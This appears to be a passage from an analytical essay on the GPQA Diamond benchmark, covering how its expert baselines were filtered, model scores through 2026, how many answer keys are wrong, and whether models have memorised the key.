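This makes the original human scores almost meaningless on Diamond. Suppose all the questions were equally hard, so that any expert had a 65% chance of getting one right and any non-expert a 34% chance. If we keep only the questions that both experts got right and at least two of the three non-experts got wrong, the experts' score is 100% and the non-experts' score is 20%, which is worse than guessing. But new experts would still score 65% and new non-experts 34%, because the filter has only selected questions on which the original experts were lucky and the original non-experts were unlucky.

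Real questions differ in difficulty, so the filter also selects questions that experts can answer more reliably. It drops questions that non-experts found easy, which may remove some of those that experts find easiest. The combined effect is hard to predict, and measuring it requires asking new experts.

OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions for *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), its announcement of the o1 model. They scored just under 70%, according to a press report excerpted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. These experts had no part in choosing the questions or answers, so their score is held-out. It is only a little above the 65% that the original experts scored on the unfiltered questions. The announcement doesn't state how many experts took part, how long they had, or whether chemists answered only chemistry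 questions, so it falls short of the standards for human baselines discussed earlier.

o1 scored 77.3% with a single attempt per question. It answered 92.8% of the physics questions correctly, but only 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. Without expert scores for each subject, we can't tell whether o1 beat the chemists at chemistry. OpenAI claimed only that o1 was better than a PhD at some problems a PhD would be expected to solve.

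### Scores in 2026

Later models score far higher overall than the experts. The 2023 and 2025 figures below come from a later OpenAI post, which gives the expert baseline as 70%. The most recent figures come from OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and from independent tests in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*.

| Who answered | Tested by | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | OpenAI's figure | 39% |
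| Experts with PhDs, 2024 | OpenAI | just under 70% |
| o1, 2024 | OpenAI | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.2, 2025 | OpenAI's figure | 92% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 2026 | OpenAI's figure | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | OpenAI | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | Vals AI | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, 2026 | OpenAI's figure | 95.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 2026 | Vals AI | 95.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI | 96.0% |

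The order of the top models means very little. Each of the 198 questions is worth about half a percentage point, so Astra's 96.0% corresponds to 190 correct answers, and its lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash is one or two questions. Even the two results for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by about one question. OpenAI also reports each model's best score at any effort setting, which favours a model that scores high by chance at one of them.

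Testers are losing interest in the benchmark for this reason. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated", and Vals AI no longer runs it on new models. Google DeepMind leaves it out of the comparison table for Gemini 4 Carbon, which is newer than any model above.

### Why the experts' disagreement doesn't cap the score

An agreement ceiling would put the limit for models somewhere between 65% and 74%. The parachute example from ChaosNLI has a real limit of this kind, because a hundred annotators split evenly and no argument could establish that either half was wrong. On a GPQA question, an argument often can show that an expert was wrong, because the question writer supplies an explanation with the answer and another expert can check each step. This happened with the admitted mistakes, where experts first chose another answer and later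 accepted that the writer was right. The same kind of check can show that a model was right where an expert made a mistake.

The experts' 70% also reflects how narrow expertise is. GPQA's creator notes in the NYU post that even experts in the same subfield can know different things. A model trained on a wide range of text from all three sciences doesn't have this problem, so it can outscore a typical PhD holder on a set of 198 questions even if, for each question, some specialist has more expertise in the subject than the model has.

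The creator nevertheless recommends using expert agreement as a ceiling when there is no better estimate of how many questions are sound. On the unfiltered questions, that would mean giving little weight to differences between models that score above 74%. This seems too strict to me, because some of the remaining 26% must be good questions that an expert got wrong without admitting it, and a model deserves credit for answering them correctly. The creator accepts that scores above 74% are meaningful on Diamond, because its filter should have removed most of the faulty questions.

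### Wrong keys

The limit that does apply comes from the key, the list of answers that the benchmark counts as correct. If a share *w* of the keyed answers is wrong, a solver who is always right scores

1 − *w*

If 5% of the answer keys in GPQA Diamond are wrong, a solver who is always right scores 95%. Human opinions vary from panel to panel, but the wrong keys are the same in every test. If exactly ten of the 198 keys are wrong, a solver who is always right gets 188 every time, and a score of 189 requires at least one wrong answer that matches a wrong key.

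| Wrong keys in Diamond | Score of a solver who is always right | Wrong keys that a model with 190 points must have matched |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 96.5% | none |
| 10 | 94.9% | at least 2 |
| 13 | 93.4% | at least 5 |
| 20 | 89.9% | at least 12 |
| 51 | 74.2% | at least 43 |

These are minimums, because a model that also gets a few sound questions wrong must match more wrong keys to reach the same score. A model can match one wrong key by luck, but a score that stays above the limit over repeated runs suggests that the model has learned the answer key or tends to make the same errors as the people who wrote it.

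A mistake in a question doesn't always make its answer key wrong. The NYU post discusses a physics question about Kraus operators, which describe how noise changes a quantum state. The question wrongly attributes the operators to the state rather than to the process that changes it, and one of its formulas has an error. A physicist told the creator that the keyed answer was still recognisable because only one option met the mathematical conditions for a valid answer. A knowledgeable solver can still answer a question like this correctly.

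The creator also suggests that models could score above the limit by predicting question writers' mistakes, and that this skill would be worth measuring in its own right. It would help a model mark exams. But someone who asks a science question usually wants the right answer, and a model that gives the answer a mistaken examiner would expect is less useful to them, even though it scores higher.

### How many keys are wrong

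The creator's estimate is very wide: between 74% and 100% of the Diamond questions are sound, and probably close to the top of that range. How close depends on how often experts agree with a faulty key. Take the pessimistic assumption that 26% of the unfiltered questions are faulty. If experts match a faulty key only by guessing, both will do so one time in 16. To reach 65% overall, they must then be right on 79% of the sound questions, so both are right on about 62% of those. Among the questions that pass, the faulty share is

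(0.26 × 0.0625) / (0.26 × 0.0625 + 0.74 × 0.625) = 3.4%

That would be about seven questions in Diamond. But if the writer's mistake is a common misconception and each expert shares it half the time, the same calculation gives 15%, or about thirty questions. (The calculation ignores the non-expert filter and the questions that qualified through an admitted mistake.)

A direct check found about as many faulty questions as we would expect from the lower figure. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 20 experts, 17 of them with PhDs, review a step-by-step solution to each of the 198 questions, which GPT-4 had drafted from the question writer's explanation. The researchers marked seven questions as unreliable because the experts disagreed with the question writers. For several of the seven, one of GPQA's original validators had also expressed doubt.

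The number of wrong keys could be lower or higher than seven. When two experts disagree, the writer may be right. But the reviewers read an argument for the keyed answer before judging it, and a plausible argument can lead a reader to miss an error. On three of the other 191 questions, a reviewer confirmed only that the redrafted solution had no new errors, not that it was correct.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) looked for wrong answer keys without asking experts. It applied item response theory, which Rodriguez and colleagues had used on SQuAD 2.0, to the answers of 114 models released between 2023 and 2026. For each question, it compared two curves for the probability that a model matches the key. One approaches 1 as models get stronger, and the other approaches 0. If the second fits better, stronger models are less likely to give the keyed answer.

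This happened on six of the 165 Diamond questions in the study, or 3.6%. Land and Bikel don't claim that these six keys are wrong. GPQA's wrong options are designed to be tempting, and the answer data would look the same if weaker models were guessing and stronger ones had all chosen the same wrong option. Only one of the six was among the 200 most suspicious items across all the benchmarks they examined. The method can also miss a wrong key if strong models have memorised it, because their answers will match it.

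One of the six asks for the ratio of silicon atoms in the outer layers of two stars. The key gives about 12.6, and the leading alternative among the models is about 3.9. An astronomer could settle that with a calculation. But the two most suspicious questions depend partly on professional judgement, so experts could keep disagreeing after reading each other's explanations. One asks what a chemist should do before simulating how a newly discovered molecule binds to its target, and the other asks which problems are the most common sources of hard-to-spot errors in genomics.

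If all seven of the questions that Recchia and colleagues marked have wrong answer keys, and no others do, a solver who is always right scores 96.5%. Astra scores one question lower. If all six of Land and Bikel's questions also have wrong keys, and the two lists don't overlap, there are 13 wrong keys and the always-right solver's score falls to 93.4%, below Astra and several other models. Whether current scores are above or below that solver's score therefore depends on a few disputed questions.

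The scores are also evidence about how many answers in the key are wrong. If 51 are wrong, the worst case that GPQA's creator allows, Astra must have matched at least 43 of those wrong answers. A model that works out its answers is very unlikely to do that, so either far fewer answers in the key are wrong or the models have seen the key.

### Whether models have seen the answers

GPQA has been public since 2023, so its questions and answers may be in models' training data. There seems to be no published estimate of how much this affects scores on Diamond. For MMLU, an older multiple-choice benchmark, *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models on 513 questions and flagged an average of 72.5% as memorised. The test has models guess hidden parts of a question and gives credit for partial matches. A model that knows the subject could guess some of those parts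 without having seen the question, so the figure may be too high, and it can't be applied to GPQA.

Questions with wrong answer keys are a better place to look for memorised answers, because a model has little reason to choose the key's wrong option unless it has seen the key or shares the writer's mistake. Land and Bikel tried this on benchmarks that test whether a model can pick the better of several responses. One reward model, which is trained to score other models' responses, agreed with 78% of the suspected wrong labels, compared with 38% for similar models. They consider leaked data a plausible explanation, but the developers may also have tuned the model too closely to public benchmarks.

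The same check on Diamond would need each model's answers to individual questions. Suppose the key is wrong on the seven questions where Recchia and colleagues doubted it. Astra would score 96.0% if it disagreed with the key on those seven and one other, or if it matched the key on all seven and missed eight sound questions. In the first case, it is nearly perfect and most of its apparent errors are errors in the key. In the second, it probably either learned the key or shares several of the question writers' misconceptions. Experts would also have to settle whether the key is right on the seven questions.
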